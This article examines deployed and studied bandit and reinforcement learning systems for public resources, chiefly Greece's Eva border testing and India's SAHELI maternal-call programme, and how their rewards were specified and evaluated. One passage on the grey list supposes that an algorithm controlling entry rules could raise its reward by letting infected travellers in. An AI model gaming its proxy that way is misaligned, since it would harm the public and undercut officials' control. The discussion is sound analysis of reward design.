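# What deployed reinforcement learning systems allocating public resources reveal about reward specification

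## What are these systems, and where have they been used?

Public bodies and charities often have fewer tests, phone calls, grants or inspectors than they need, and they increasingly use software to help decide who gets them. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) describe agencies adopting tools that rank people for scarce services. These tools usually apply a formula fitted to old records. Far fewer organisations have tried software that keeps learning while it allocates. It picks some people, records what happened to them, and adjusts its next picks. This is reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a number called the reward.

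Reward specification means choosing what the reward counts, how to weigh it, when to measure it, and which limits apply. A health ministry wants fewer infections to cross its border and a charity wants healthier mothers, but a program has no direct measure of either a week later. The reward has to be based on something staff can count soon enough for the program to learn from it.

### How a bandit learns

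Most of the known systems are bandits. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the result of each choice, but gets no result for the options it didn't choose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing several machines with unknown odds can find the good ones only by playing them, and every pull on a bad one costs money.

Suppose a health department has ten tests a day to divide between two clinics and wants to find as many infections as it can. The department doesn't know that 10% of the people at clinic A are infected and 30% at clinic B. On the first day it sends five tests to each clinic and finds one infection at A and none at B. Five tests at B will find no infections about one time in six. If the department goes only by these results, it will send all ten tests to A from then on and find about one infection a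 day, instead of about three at B. It will never discover the mistake, because it gets no more results from B.

The remedy is exploration, which means choosing an option partly to learn about it and not only for its expected reward. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, explores by choosing each option with the probability that it is the best, given the data so far. The department could start by treating every infection rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at both clinics. After s positive and f negative tests at a clinic, a Beta(s + 1, f + 1) distribution describes what the department believes about that clinic's rate. The first day gives Beta(2, 5) for A and Beta(1, 6) for B, and a random draw from B's distribution is higher than one from A's 23% of the time. If the department makes a new pair of draws for each test and sends the test to the clinic with the higher draw, two or three of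 the next day's ten tests go to B. Suppose B gets two tests and one is positive, while one of A's eight is positive. The probability that B is the better clinic rises to 53%, and the third day's tests split about evenly. As results build up, nearly all the tests go to B.

Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues (2023), in *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding*, used much the same procedure in Columbus, Ohio, to choose which library branches a pop-up COVID-19 testing team would visit. They began with informed guesses, such as 6 positives in 60 tests for one branch, based on earlier testing days and advice from people who knew the local epidemic. For each outing, they then sent the team to the branch with the highest draw. The algorithm controlled only the last two weeks of the three-month study and picked four sites, far too few to show whether it chose better than a person using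 a map would.

Another way to explore is to rank options by how good they might plausibly be. Suppose 2 of 20 tests are positive in one neighbourhood and 20 of 200 in another. Both have a rate of 10%, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 32% in the first and 15% in the second, so the first gets priority. Chugg, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Allocation Schemes of COVID-19 Testing Resources*, tried this bandit-style rule for two months of door-to-door testing in East San Jose, California. They compared it with choosing areas that had many confirmed cases and with letting community health workers decide where to go. Tests under the bandit-style rule were positive 10.8% of the time, compared with 2.6% under the case-count rule and 6.4% when health workers chose.

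### People who differ, people who change, and planning ahead

The clinic example treats everyone at a clinic alike. A contextual bandit also uses known features of each person or case. *An Adaptive Targeted Field Experiment* (Caria, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) sorted jobseekers in Jordan into 16 groups by nationality, sex, schooling and work history, and adjusted the odds of receiving each kind of help separately for each group. Greece's border-testing system, Eva, grouped arriving travellers by country, region, age and sex (Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*).

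*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) describes SAHELI, a system that allocated a limited number of health workers' phone calls among mothers in India who were listening less to a charity's recorded health messages. SAHELI is a restless bandit, which means it treats each person's state as changing whether or not the algorithm chooses them. As a hypothetical example, a health worker might be able to call only one of three mothers. Asha has a 90% chance of listening next week with or without a call. Bina's chance is 20% without a call and 60% with one, and Chitra's is 10% without and 20% with. A system that calls the mother most likely to stop listening would choose Chitra. A restless bandit would choose Bina, because a call raises her chance of listening by 40 percentage points, compared with 10 for Chitra and none for Asha.

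That choice is based on a priority score called the Whittle index, which measures how much an intervention is worth now. Formally, it is the smallest bonus for leaving a person alone that would make the planner indifferent between acting and not acting. If we look only one week ahead and count one point for a mother who listens, the index is 0 for Asha, 0.4 for Bina and 0.1 for Chitra. The real calculation also counts later weeks.

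In a plain bandit, today's choice adds to the algorithm's data but doesn't affect who turns up tomorrow. In full reinforcement learning, choices also change the situation, so the algorithm has to plan a sequence of them. Restless bandits lie in between. Choices affect people's states, but each person's state changes separately, and only the shared budget links them.

A simple index was not enough for a project in Uganda. In *Optimizing Vital Sign Monitoring in Resource-Constrained Maternal Care*, Boehmer, Zhao and colleagues (2024) studied how to allocate scarce wireless vital-sign monitors in the maternity unit of Mbarara Regional Referral Hospital, which handles about 9,000 deliveries a year. Each mother must wear a monitor for a minimum time after birth, for instance two hours, and may keep it for at most 24 hours. Once staff take it off, she cannot easily get it back. When another woman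 gives birth and no monitor is free, the algorithm decides whose to remove. Boehmer and colleagues framed this as a restless bandit but solved it with proximal policy optimisation, a standard full reinforcement learning method that runs a policy in a simulator and shifts it towards choices that turned out better than expected.

All of this took place in simulation, with hospital trials still to come. The learned policy did far better than any simple rule when the simulated patients were modelled on intensive-care records from Boston. When they were modelled on 100 women in Mbarara, it clearly beat removing a monitor at random, but its lead of 20 to 29% over the common-sense rule of taking the monitor from the woman with the least abnormal readings was not statistically significant.

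Most government ranking systems are simpler than this. A fixed risk score predicts something about each case from past records, and officials favour the cases with the highest scores. The US Internal Revenue Service scores tax returns this way, using a formula that it fits to a separate random sample of audits, as Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) explain in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. The IRS never uses this score to choose returns to learn from, and the score changes only when staff refit the formula.

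### What goes into a reward

The goal is what the public body wants to achieve. The reward is the number the algorithm is designed to maximize, and it is a proxy when it stands in for the goal. In the two-clinic example, the goal might be less illness in the city, and the proxy is the number of infections found. A constraint is a limit the algorithm must satisfy regardless of the effect on the reward, such as a minimum of two tests a day for each clinic.

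Designers can treat the same concern as a constraint or as part of the reward, as an example from Kenya's courts shows. The judiciary sends some civil cases to court-appointed mediators before trial, and an officer picks the mediator. The mediation office prefers that nobody handle more than three cases at once. But every case needs a mediator on arrival, so a hard limit would sometimes leave no one to assign. *SMaRT* (Farabi, Marti Pinto and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the limit into the reward. Its algorithm maximises the expected rate of agreement minus a penalty of λ times the square of each mediator's excess caseload. The penalty is λ for a mediator one case over the limit and 4λ for a mediator two cases over.

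The choice of λ determines the balance between reaching agreements and avoiding overload. In simulations built from 30,633 cases from 2016 to 2025, with mediators' abilities known in advance, a λ of 0.01 led to agreement in 61.7% of cases, while the average mediator accumulated 53 case-days of overload a year. A λ of 0.5 reduced overload to less than one case-day a year and agreement to 57.4%. More court data would not settle which value is better, because that depends on how many agreements are worth giving up to save mediators' time. Raising the penalty did little to even out caseloads. On the Gini index, where 0 means equal caseloads and 100% means that one mediator has every case, the low λ scored 87% and the high λ 75%, compared with 26% for a rule that always picks the least busy mediator.

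In those runs, the algorithm did not have to learn mediators' abilities. When it had to estimate them from an uneven record like the courts', with λ at 0.01, the version that explored in a way similar to Thompson sampling reached 49.5% agreement. The version that always trusted its current estimates reached 44.8%, because it kept returning to mediators with long records and neglected new ones who might have been better. Exploration accounts for most of the gain, since a far simpler Thompson rule that avoided busy mediators reached 48.9% with almost no overload.

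The Kenyan algorithm had not assigned live cases when Farabi and colleagues wrote their paper. The judiciary was piloting a feature that suggests a mediator for an officer to approve. The new algorithm was expected to generate these suggestions, and a year-long randomised trial had ethics approval.

λ is a decision about weight, one of four choices that any reward involves. The others are what to count, when to measure it, and whose results the algorithm sees.

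Small differences in how the reward is defined matter in these systems. Rayo and colleagues wanted to find the most new cases, but their algorithm ranked libraries by a sampled estimate of the share of tests that come back positive. A library where 50 people turn up and 6% are infected yields three cases, yet it ranks below one where 10 turn up and 10% are infected, which yields one. In East San Jose, half of the visits that health workers chose themselves led to at least one test, compared with under a quarter of those chosen by the bandit-style rule. A reward of infections found per door knocked would therefore have favoured the rule much less, if at all. The method used in the Ugandan simulation could handle only penalties that run in one direction, so a heart rate above 120 beats a minute lowers the reward but a dangerously slow one does not.

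Above its threshold, the Ugandan penalty for heart rate h is exp((h − 120)/17), which gives 2.7 points at 137 beats a minute and 7.4 at 154. For blood oxygen below 90%, the divisor is 4. The two divisors therefore express a clinical judgement that 17 extra heartbeats a minute count exactly as much as a loss of four percentage points of oxygen.

In *Scaling the Queue*, Aldridge, Donat and colleagues (2026) trained algorithms to decide which complaints to New York City's Department of Buildings need an inspector now and which can wait. The complaints concern boilers, scaffolds, heating and other building problems. The paper publishes the weights in its general reward, which is a weighted sum of speed, cost, equity between richer and poorer neighbourhoods, and keeping tenants housed. For boilers, a missed defect was penalised 26 times as heavily as a needless escalation. With this weighting,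 the best policy caught 98.7% of defects, but 78% of the complaints it escalated involved no defect. For elevators, the department's current rule scored higher than every learned policy. The work used only past records and simulation, and Aldridge and colleagues call the results "decision-support prototypes".

A bandit can learn only as fast as its results come back, and these systems measure their rewards after different delays. Greek laboratories returned results within 24 to 48 hours. The Jordan trial measured employment six weeks after the offer of help. Mediation in Kenya has a 70-day window, after which the courts know whether the parties agreed but not whether they will keep to the agreement. In many of these cases, waiting longer would bring the reward closer to the goal, but the algorithm would make decisions without results for longer.

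A bandit gets no direct data on the people it doesn't select. The Ugandan reward covers every mother on the ward, whether or not she wears a monitor. A simulator can compute that reward, but in the hospital only the women wearing monitors would provide continuous readings. New York's records have a similar gap, because a complaint that nobody escalated seldom leads to a recorded defect. Poorer neighbourhoods also report problems less readily, so counting escalations per complaint makes the service they get look better than it is. Aldridge and colleagues describe a correction for this and list applying it to the department's data as their most urgent next step.

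### The known cases and their status

Researchers use the word "deployed" loosely. Farabi and colleagues, for example, list the Ugandan work among deployed bandits, although it has only run on simulated patients. The table uses three levels. "In operation" means the algorithm's choices decided who got the resource in a working public service. "Field trial" means its choices decided this for real people within a study. "Study on past data" covers everything researchers ran on old records or simulations built from them.

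| Case | Place and dates | What the algorithm allocates | Reward | Status | Account by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Border tests (Eva) | Greece, August to October 2020 | COVID-19 tests for arriving travellers | Infected travellers without symptoms found | In operation | Bastani and colleagues |
| Maternal health calls (SAHELI) | India, April 2022 to summer 2025 | Health workers' phone calls | 1 for each week in which a mother listens to a message for over 30 seconds | In operation | Verma and colleagues |
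| Job-search support | Jordan, February to December 2019 | Cash, information or a motivational nudge | Wage work six weeks later | Field trial | Caria and colleagues |
| Adaptive clinical trials | Various places and dates | Treatments under test | A patient outcome that the trial team selects | Field trial | Individual trial teams |
| Tax audits | United States, audits of 2006 to 2014 | Audits | Change in tax owed after the audit | Study on past data | Henderson and colleagues |
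| Door-to-door COVID-19 tests | East San Jose, December 2020 to February 2021 | Health workers' visits | Positive share of tests, at its plausible upper end | Field trial | Chugg and colleagues |
| Pop-up COVID-19 tests | Columbus, Ohio, August to October 2021 | A testing team's outings | Positive share of tests | Field trial | Rayo and colleagues |
| Court mediators | Kenya, cases of 2016 to 2025 | Mediators | Agreement rate minus an overload penalty | Study on past data; trial approved | Farabi and colleagues |
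| Vital-sign monitors | Uganda, 2024 | Wireless monitors | Penalties for abnormal readings | Study on past data | Boehmer and colleagues |
| Building complaints | New York, mainly records of 2020 to 2026 | Inspections and other responses | Weighted sum of speed, cost, equity and housing retention | Study on past data | Aldridge and colleagues |

Only two of the ten ran as a working service, and both have ended. Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the public sector had "not yet widely adopted" such methods, and that remains largely true after the work of 2025 and 2026. *Learning to Call* (2025) adds a field trial of a bandit for sending maternal-health messages by phone. Elsewhere, simulation is common even for urgent problems. *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, a scoping review, describes a program that rationed weeks of school closure in a simulated influenza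 pandemic in Great Britain. Clinical research is the exception, as Caria and colleagues note that medical trials increasingly use adaptive designs, in which the odds of receiving each treatment can shift as results come in.

The field is small, and its claims to be first overlap. In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues write that Eva was, to the best of their knowledge, the first bandit algorithm to run at national scale in a high-stakes public application. Rayo and colleagues describe their Columbus study as the first real-world use of bandit algorithms for disease surveillance, though Eva was already being used to choose whom to test at Greek borders a year earlier.

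Nearly all the evidence comes from the people who built the systems, often together with staff of the organization that used them. The builders know things that no outsider could, such as why a threshold was set where it was, but they also chose the reward and the comparison used to measure how well the algorithm did on it. Independent checks are scarce. One exception is *Inference on the Value of Policy Improvement in Adaptive Experiments* (2026), which re-estimates the value of the targeting in the Jordan trial from the trial's data.

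## What did Greece tell its border-testing system to maximise?

Greece reopened to tourists on 1 July 2020 because its government felt it could not afford to lose the summer season, but it had far too few COVID-19 tests for everyone who would arrive. Its scientific committee trusted only PCR tests, and new PCR machines took three to six months to obtain. Laboratories pooled samples in groups of five to test more people. Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania told WBUR's *Smarter health* (2022) that they could still test only about 7,500 of the 30,000 to 100,000 travellers who arrived each day.

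The government first planned to test travellers at random. Kimon Drakopoulos, a Greek data scientist at the University of Southern California, thought an algorithm would do better and emailed the prime minister, who agreed within hours to meet him, according to a profile by MIT LIDS, the laboratory where Drakopoulos had studied. He, Bastani and Vishal Gupta then built Eva with epidemiologists from the Greek COVID-19 task force.

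From 6 August to the end of October, Eva ran at all 40 airports, seaports and land crossings open to travellers. One member of each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arriving. Eva selected whom to test, and border staff scanned a QR code to see the selection. Anyone they tested had to self-isolate until the result came back. In the peak season of August and September, Eva processed about 42,000 forms a day, and staff tested about 17% of arriving households. The software cost $17 to $25 a day to run. Most of the effort went into the 32 laboratories and 400 health workers that supported it.

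### The objective

Bastani, Drakopoulos and Gupta, in *Reinforcement Learning for Public Health*, write the objective as a formula:

maximise E[ Σₜ Σₓ Σₑ Tₓₑ(t) · Rₓ(t) ]

Tₓₑ(t) is the number of tests given to travellers of type x at entry point e on day t. Rₓ(t) is the chance that a traveller of that type is infected on that day, and E is the expected value. If 0.3% of a type are infected, 1,000 tests will catch three infections on average. The objective adds up the expected number of infections caught across all traveller types, entry points and days of the season.

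Two constraints apply at each entry point every day:

Σₓ Tₓₑ(t) ≤ Bₑ(t) and Tₓₑ(t) ≤ Aₓₑ(t)

The number of tests at an entry point cannot exceed its budget, B, which the Secretary General of Public Health set. The number of tests given to each type of traveller also cannot exceed the number of travellers of that type who arrive, A.

If officials had known R, they could simply have tested the riskiest arrivals at each port until the tests ran out. But nobody knew R, and it kept changing as the epidemic moved, so the algorithm had to explore. The formula doesn't need a separate reward for exploration because the sum covers the whole season. A test that finds no infection today can still raise the total if its result leads to better choices next week.

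The formula leaves out the project's second aim, which was to give officials reliable estimates of infection rates among travellers from each country so that they could decide which countries needed stricter entry rules. Maximising the number of infections caught gives little reason to estimate a country's rate accurately once that country is clearly not among the riskiest.

### From forms to tests

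The forms offered ten age bands, three gender options and about 17,000 regions of origin, which makes more than 500,000 combinations, far too many to estimate from about 5,400 tests a day. Bastani and colleagues therefore started with one type per country. Once a week they ran a LASSO regression, a statistical method that keeps only the most useful predictors, to find groups with more infections than their country's average would suggest. If Madrid stood out, "Spain" became two types, "Madrid" and "the rest of Spain". The regression picked out a handful of regions that summer but never an age group or a gender, so in practice Eva targeted people by where they came from. One likely reason age and gender were never picked out is that each form gave them for only one household member.

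Eva then estimated each type's infection rate from the latest 14 days of results. Only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected, so raw percentages could be very misleading. If one of 50 travellers tested from a small country is positive, the raw rate is 2%, ten times the average. The team found that the raw percentages for 1 September were less accurate on average than assuming that nobody from any country was infected.

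Eva instead pulled each raw rate towards the average, a method known as empirical Bayes:

estimate = (S × m + n × r) / (S + n)

The prior mean, m, is the average rate across types, and r is the raw rate among the n people tested. The prior strength, S, is the number of tests that m counts as. Eva calculated m and S from the test data, separately for countries under different entry rules. Suppose m is 0.2% and S is 300. The small country's estimate is then (300 × 0.2% + 50 × 2%) / 350, or about 0.46% instead of 2%. If 100 of 5,000 people had tested positive, the raw rate would also be 2%, but the estimate would be 1.9%, because it would be based on 100 times as many tests.

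To decide who came first, Eva used a score called the optimistic Gittins index, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to the estimated rate. The calculation pretends that one more test would reveal a type's true rate, R. A planner could then either keep testing that type or switch to another with a known rate of λ. The index is the λ at which the planner would be indifferent between starting with one and starting with the other:

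λ = (1 − γ) × E[R] + γ × E[max(R, λ)]

The discount factor, γ, sets how much the future counts. Suppose it is 0.5. A type with a known rate of 0.4% has an index of 0.4%. Another type's rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.7%, so its expected rate is also 0.4%. Its index is higher, at 0.5%, because the planner can catch more infections if the rate turns out to be high and switch to another type if it turns out to be low. The uncertain type would get tests ahead of one with a known rate of 0.45%.

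Delays complicated this ranking because Eva had to allocate all of a day's tests before the day began, and results took up to two days. Without an adjustment, the type with the highest index would have stayed at the top until results came back, and Eva could have allocated it thousands of tests in the meantime. The team therefore had Eva update a type's record as soon as it allocated a test. If the estimated rate is 0.46%, the algorithm adds 0.0046 of a positive result and 0.9954 of a negative one. The estimate stays the same, but the uncertainty shrinks and the index falls. In the small-country example, 350 pending tests would reduce the estimate's standard deviation from 0.36 to 0.25 percentage points.

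Bastani and colleagues compared the allocations for 1 September with and without this correction. They estimated 2.89 cases per 1,000 travellers for one country (type A) and 0.54 for another (type J). Without the correction, the algorithm would have tested more than half of the type J travellers but only about 30% of type A. With it, the algorithm tested nearly all of type A and very few of type J.

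The team also made Eva treat its estimates as less certain than the data implied. Before each day's allocation, they typically cut the weight of the evidence for every type to between 10% and 50%, which raised the index of types with few recent tests. They tuned this setting so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests a fortnight, which they considered roughly enough to tell a country with an infection rate of 0.5% from one with 0.1%. The margin is thin, since 500 tests would find an average of 2.5 infections in the first country and 0.5 in the second. If the alarm level were two positives, the tests would miss the riskier country 29% of the time. Officials usually began to discuss stricter entry rules at 0.5%, so this setting also served the project's second aim, although it was not part of the objective.

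Finally, Eva chose where to use each test. Travellers from North Macedonia came through only a few entry points, while Germans came through many. If a small port used up its tests on Germans, it might have none left for rarer travellers. Eva therefore looked at the ports where the chosen type was arriving, assigned the test to the one with the most tests left, and picked a traveller of that type at random. As a side effect, a low-risk type could get many tests simply because its travellers arrived at a port with spare capacity.

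### Tests that looked wasteful

For most of the season, an algorithm that maximised only the number of infections found each day would have skipped about 40% of the travellers Eva tested. Testing them instead of the travellers that algorithm would have chosen lowered the average estimated infection rate among those tested by about 20%. Some of the team's collaborators in Greece at first thought these tests were wasteful.

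Bastani and colleagues answered with a chart of each traveller type's estimated infection rate and its confidence interval. A type could have a moderate estimate but an interval wide enough to include a high rate, and only more tests could show whether the true rate was moderate or high. The epidemic could also change quickly, and without recent results for the types that looked safer, Eva could have missed an outbreak among them. Most of the exploratory tests went to types with medium infection rates, so those tests also caught some infections.

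The same need to explain decisions influenced the choice of algorithm. Thompson sampling uses random draws, so a type's rank can change for no visible reason, whereas the Gittins index always gives the same score for the same data.

### How much better than random testing?

The government knew how many infections Eva had caught, but not how many another rule would have caught, because that rule would have tested different people. Off-policy evaluation uses recorded data to estimate what a different allocation rule would have achieved. Bastani and colleagues used a form of it called inverse propensity weighting. For each infection Eva found, they divided the other rule's probability of testing that type of traveller by Eva's probability of doing so. The sum of these ratios is an estimate of how many infections the other rule would have caught.

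Suppose 1,000 people arrive from a risky country and 4,000 from a safer one, and there are 1,000 tests. Eva tests 800 people from the risky country and finds eight infections, then tests 200 from the safer one and finds one. Random testing would cover 20% of each group. It would find about two infections among arrivals from the risky country, because Eva tests four times as many of them, and about four among arrivals from the safer country, because Eva tests only a quarter as many. That makes about six infections to Eva's nine, so Eva is 1.5 times as effective.

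The method works only if Eva tested some people of every type and chose them at random within each type. The exploratory tests therefore made the evaluation possible. If Eva had tested nobody from the safer country, there would have been no infections from that country to reweight, and the estimate for random testing would have been too low. The team excluded the 0.6% of arrivals whom border agents, rather than Eva, chose for testing. The main weakness is that a single infection in a group with few tests can greatly change the result. To limit this, the team dropped the cases with the most extreme weights from both sides of the comparison.

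The evaluation compared Eva with random testing and with three rules that tested travellers in proportion to their home country's published cases per person, deaths per person or share of positive tests. Each method had the same number of tests.

| Alternative rule | Its catch as a share of Eva's, peak season | Eva's advantage | Its catch as a share of Eva's, October | Eva's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
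| Random testing | 54.1% (±8.7) | 1.85 times | 73.4% (±11.0) | 1.36 times |
| Published cases | 69.0% (±9.4) | 1.45 times | 91.5% (±11.7) | 1.09 times |
| Published deaths | 72.7% (±10.6) | 1.37 times | 88.8% (±10.5) | 1.13 times |
| Published positive share | 79.7% (±9.3) | 1.25 times | 87.1% (±10.4) | 1.14 times |

The error bars appear to be one standard error, which the team calculated on cautious assumptions. If so, a 95% interval for Eva's advantage over random testing in the peak season runs from about 1.4 to 2.7 times. Eva was clearly better than random testing in that period. In October, its lead over the rules based on published figures was at most about 1.2 standard errors, too little to show that it was better.

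Eva's advantage shrank because tests became less scarce. Greece tested 18% of arrivals in the peak season and 31% in October. The larger the share of arrivals a country can test, the less it matters which ones it chooses.

Some accounts garble these results. The original paper gives 1.85 times as the peak-season average and "up to 2-4 times" as an upper range during peak travel. The Batch's *Who Needs a Covid Test?* reports four times in the peak season and 1.85 times outside it. A commentary in *Nature*, which Low (2021) reposted, gives two to four times for the whole peak season. Penn LDI, a research institute at Bastani's university, leads with "up to 4 times" but also mentions that random testing would have needed 85% more tests.

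The ratios alone also give little idea of scale. The team withheld the number of infections Eva caught, but 5,400 tests a day at 2 positives per 1,000 would be about 11 a day. Randomly testing 18% of arrivals should find about 18% of infected travellers. If Eva found 1.85 times as many, it caught roughly a third, and the other two thirds entered Greece undetected.

### Why published figures were a poor guide

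Most European governments based their travel rules on published figures, and the European Union proposed doing the same. These figures were already available, but they didn't represent tourists without symptoms, because in 2020 many countries reserved their scarce tests for patients with symptoms, often in hospital. German travellers to Greece were also younger than German adults in general, and Bastani and colleagues suspect that travellers were wealthier and more willing to take risks.

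The published figures were also often late or missing. Case counts typically lagged infection rates among travellers by nine days, though the lag was about one day for some countries and 16 for others. Between mid-April and early July, 51% of the daily testing figures for the countries concerned were missing. Spain once reported a large negative number of deaths for one day to correct earlier totals. The comparison with Eva used data that others had cleaned up afterwards, so it probably made the rules based on published figures look better than they would have been in practice.

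There is little reason to think that a better formula would have got much more out of the published figures. Bastani and colleagues trained machine learning models to predict whether more than 0.5% of a country's travellers were infected, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Four models that used only published figures scored between 0.50 and 0.52. A fifth, which could also learn that some countries were consistently riskier than their figures suggested, reached 0.62. The team had to use Eva's own estimates as the truth, and errors in those estimates would have lowered every model's score.

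### Deciding which countries faced stricter rules

Officials also used Eva's estimates to decide which countries to put on a "grey list". Travellers from a grey-listed country had to show a negative PCR test to enter Greece. Ten countries went on the list that summer, starting with Bulgaria and Romania in late July. Eva only suggested candidates. The task force discussed them, and the prime minister's office made the final decision. Officials declined to set a cut-off in advance because they wanted to be able to consider other factors.

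Grey-listing kept out healthy tourists as well as infected ones, because PCR tests were expensive and hard to get. Bastani and colleagues used a model to estimate what would have happened without it. A week after a country went on the list, arrivals were 39% lower than the model predicted, and the infection rate among those who still came was 44% lower. By these estimates, about two-thirds fewer infected travellers arrived.

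To measure what Eva added, the team compared the actual grey-listing decisions with making the same ones nine days later, the typical delay in published case counts. They estimate that in the peak season, acting earlier kept out another 6.7 (±1.2) infected travellers for every 100 Eva caught at the border. The error bar covers only the model's prediction errors, not the assumption that officials without Eva would have chosen the same countries nine days late. They might have missed some countries altogether, which would make Eva's contribution larger, or added some sooner out of caution, which would make it smaller.

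The grey list also shows why it mattered that people kept control of the entry rules. An infected person who stays at home does not add to the number of infections caught at the border. If the algorithm had also controlled the grey list, with the same reward, letting in travellers from risky countries and testing them would have increased its reward, even though many infected travellers would have gone undetected. Greek officials instead wanted to keep the number of undetected infected arrivals low enough for contact tracers to cope.

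### What the objective left out

Bastani told WBUR that the system was meant to find infected travellers "so that they're not going to beaches, and clubs and infecting people". The goal was therefore to prevent spread inside Greece, and catching infections was a proxy for that.

The proxy gave every infection the same weight. An infected traveller going to nightclubs for a week counted the same as one going to a remote cottage, and someone about to become infectious counted the same as someone who had nearly recovered. A reward closer to the goal would have multiplied each infection by the number of people the traveller was likely to infect. Suppose 0.4% of one type of traveller are infected and each would infect three people in Greece, while 0.5% of another type are infected and each would infect one. Eva's objective favours testing the second type, because a thousand tests would find five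 infections rather than four, but those tests could prevent 12 further infections if they went to the first type and only five if they went to the second.

Greece had some of the information needed for such weights. The form asked where travellers would stay, and the Ministry of Civil Protection combined their itineraries with Eva's estimates to decide where in Greece to send mobile testing teams. But scientists still disagreed about basic facts, including how long people remained infectious, so the weights would have been guesses. Better ones would have needed more intrusive questions, and the team had already left occupation off the form to protect privacy. Collecting data on onward spread would also have taken weeks of contact tracing, whereas a test result took two days. Equal weights were probably the best choice available in August 2020, but with them, catching 1.85 times as many infections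 does not imply any particular reduction in illness.

Neither the reward nor the evaluation included infections or deaths inside Greece, so evidence on those must come from elsewhere. *Molecular Epidemiology of SARS-CoV-2 in Greece* (Kostaki, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) compared the genomes of 389 virus samples from Greece with samples from around the world. Kostaki and colleagues estimated that 41% of infections in the March samples came from abroad. The share fell to 11.5% from April to June, under strict travel restrictions, and to 8.8% from July to September, after the borders reopened. Cases in Greece rose in August, but the imported share did not. Kostaki and colleagues conclude that screening and other public health measures prevented imported cases from spreading further.

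The data are too sparse to support that conclusion. The sample includes only 132 of the 15,869 cases diagnosed from July to September. About 91% of all the samples came from Attica, the region around Athens, and only four came from Aegean islands, where many tourists go. With fewer than one case in 100 sequenced, a chain of 20 local infections would almost never contribute more than one genome, so it would look like an imported case that spread no further. The number of imported cases may also have risen even as their share fell. If 8.8% of all the summer cases came from abroad, that would be about 1,400, compared with about 215 from April to June, although more testing accounts for part of the increase.

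Bogogiannidou, Koureas and colleagues (2023), in *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic*, tested leftover blood samples for antibodies in Crete, which received about two million travellers in 2020. In December, an estimated 2.58% of people in Crete had been infected, compared with 10.75% on the mainland. This is some evidence that summer tourism did not lead to a worse autumn on the island. But the gap opened only in November and December, when few tourists were left. In September the estimates were 1.22% for Crete and 1.12% for the mainland, and only 39 of the 3,785 samples from Crete were positive over the seven months of the study. Bogogiannidou and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including warm weather, outdoor activities and limited contact between tourists and residents. They also cite studies elsewhere that found lasting effects of travel on infections.

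Both studies share authors with the Eva project's papers, so neither is independent. More importantly, neither compares Greece under Eva with Greece under random testing. They suggest that tourism was not the main source of Greek infections in 2020, but they don't show how much of that was due to Eva.

### Why Greece stopped using Eva

Eva stopped at the end of October 2020, when the tourist season was over and Greece was returning to lockdown. The government did not bring it back the next summer. By then tests were easier to get and vaccines were available, and one of the researchers told The Batch that Greece required every visitor to show proof of vaccination or a negative test. Border staff therefore no longer had to ration tests. Canada and several European countries had asked the team about Eva by 2022, according to WBUR, but each would have had to adapt it to its own privacy and immigration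 rules.

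## Did maximising phone listening improve mothers' health?

Eva's reward counted infections, which Greece wanted to catch. The reward in SAHELI, the Indian system, was further from the goal of ARMMAN, the charity that used it from April 2022 to summer 2025. ARMMAN wants healthier mothers and babies, but the algorithm maximised the number of weeks in which women listened to recorded phone messages.

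ARMMAN sends these messages through its mMitra programme in Mumbai and nearby cities. Pregnant women and new mothers get a message of a minute or two each week until the child's first birthday, matched to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. About 90% of the women live below the World Bank's poverty line. Roughly 22% drop out in the first three months, so health workers phone some of the women to explain why the messages matter and to sort out practical problems. SAHELI selected which women they phoned. The others still got the messages, and any woman could ask for a call.

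Verma and colleagues write that SAHELI benefited more than 350,000 mothers. In 2022, about 20,000 women were joining every month, and the health workers could make 1,000 calls a week. At that rate, they would have made only about 170,000 calls in the whole period, so the 350,000 probably includes women whom the algorithm ranked but nobody phoned.

### Why the reward counted listening

Each week, the reward for a woman was 1 if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and 0 otherwise. The average message lasts a minute. ARMMAN's experts helped define this reward, according to *Increasing Impact of Mobile Health Programs* (Verma, Singh and colleagues, 2022).

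The phone company logs the length of every automated call, so ARMMAN had a new result each week for every woman, including those no health worker had phoned. Greece, by contrast, had no direct results for the travellers it didn't test. Measuring health would have meant finding and interviewing each mother months later, too late to help plan the next week's calls.

ARMMAN also had some evidence that the messages worked. In a 2016 randomised trial, Hegde and Doshi found that tailored voice messages improved babies' birth weight and mothers' knowledge of infant care. For *Effects of an mHealth voice message service (mMitra) on maternal health knowledge* (2020), Murthy, Chandrasekharan and colleagues followed 1,516 women in the mMitra group and 500 in a control group between 2015 and 2017. Later papers on SAHELI cite both studies as evidence that regular listening leads to better care.

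But these studies tested whether women benefit from the programme as a whole. SAHELI relied on a narrower claim, that a woman already in the programme benefits when a phone call gets her to listen more. That claim could be false even if the programme works. For example, the first few messages might provide most of the benefit, or the women who respond to a call might already know what the messages teach.

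The reward also missed differences that could matter for health. A call that raised a woman's listening from 25 seconds to 35 added a point, while one that raised it from 35 seconds to the full message added nothing. The phone log didn't record who was listening. When the SAHELI team asked 134 people about a health worker's call from the year before, four were husbands who replied that they hadn't asked their wives. Another 13 people said that the call had helped because the health worker corrected the delivery date, so the right messages now arrived. The reward counted half a minute of listening the same whether or not the message was the right one. It also gave every woman's week the same weight, although *IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) reports that many calls went to low-risk women with little to gain.

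### How SAHELI ranked the women

Every week, SAHELI classified each woman as listening or not listening. It used four probabilities that she would listen the next week, one for each combination of her current state and whether she received a call.

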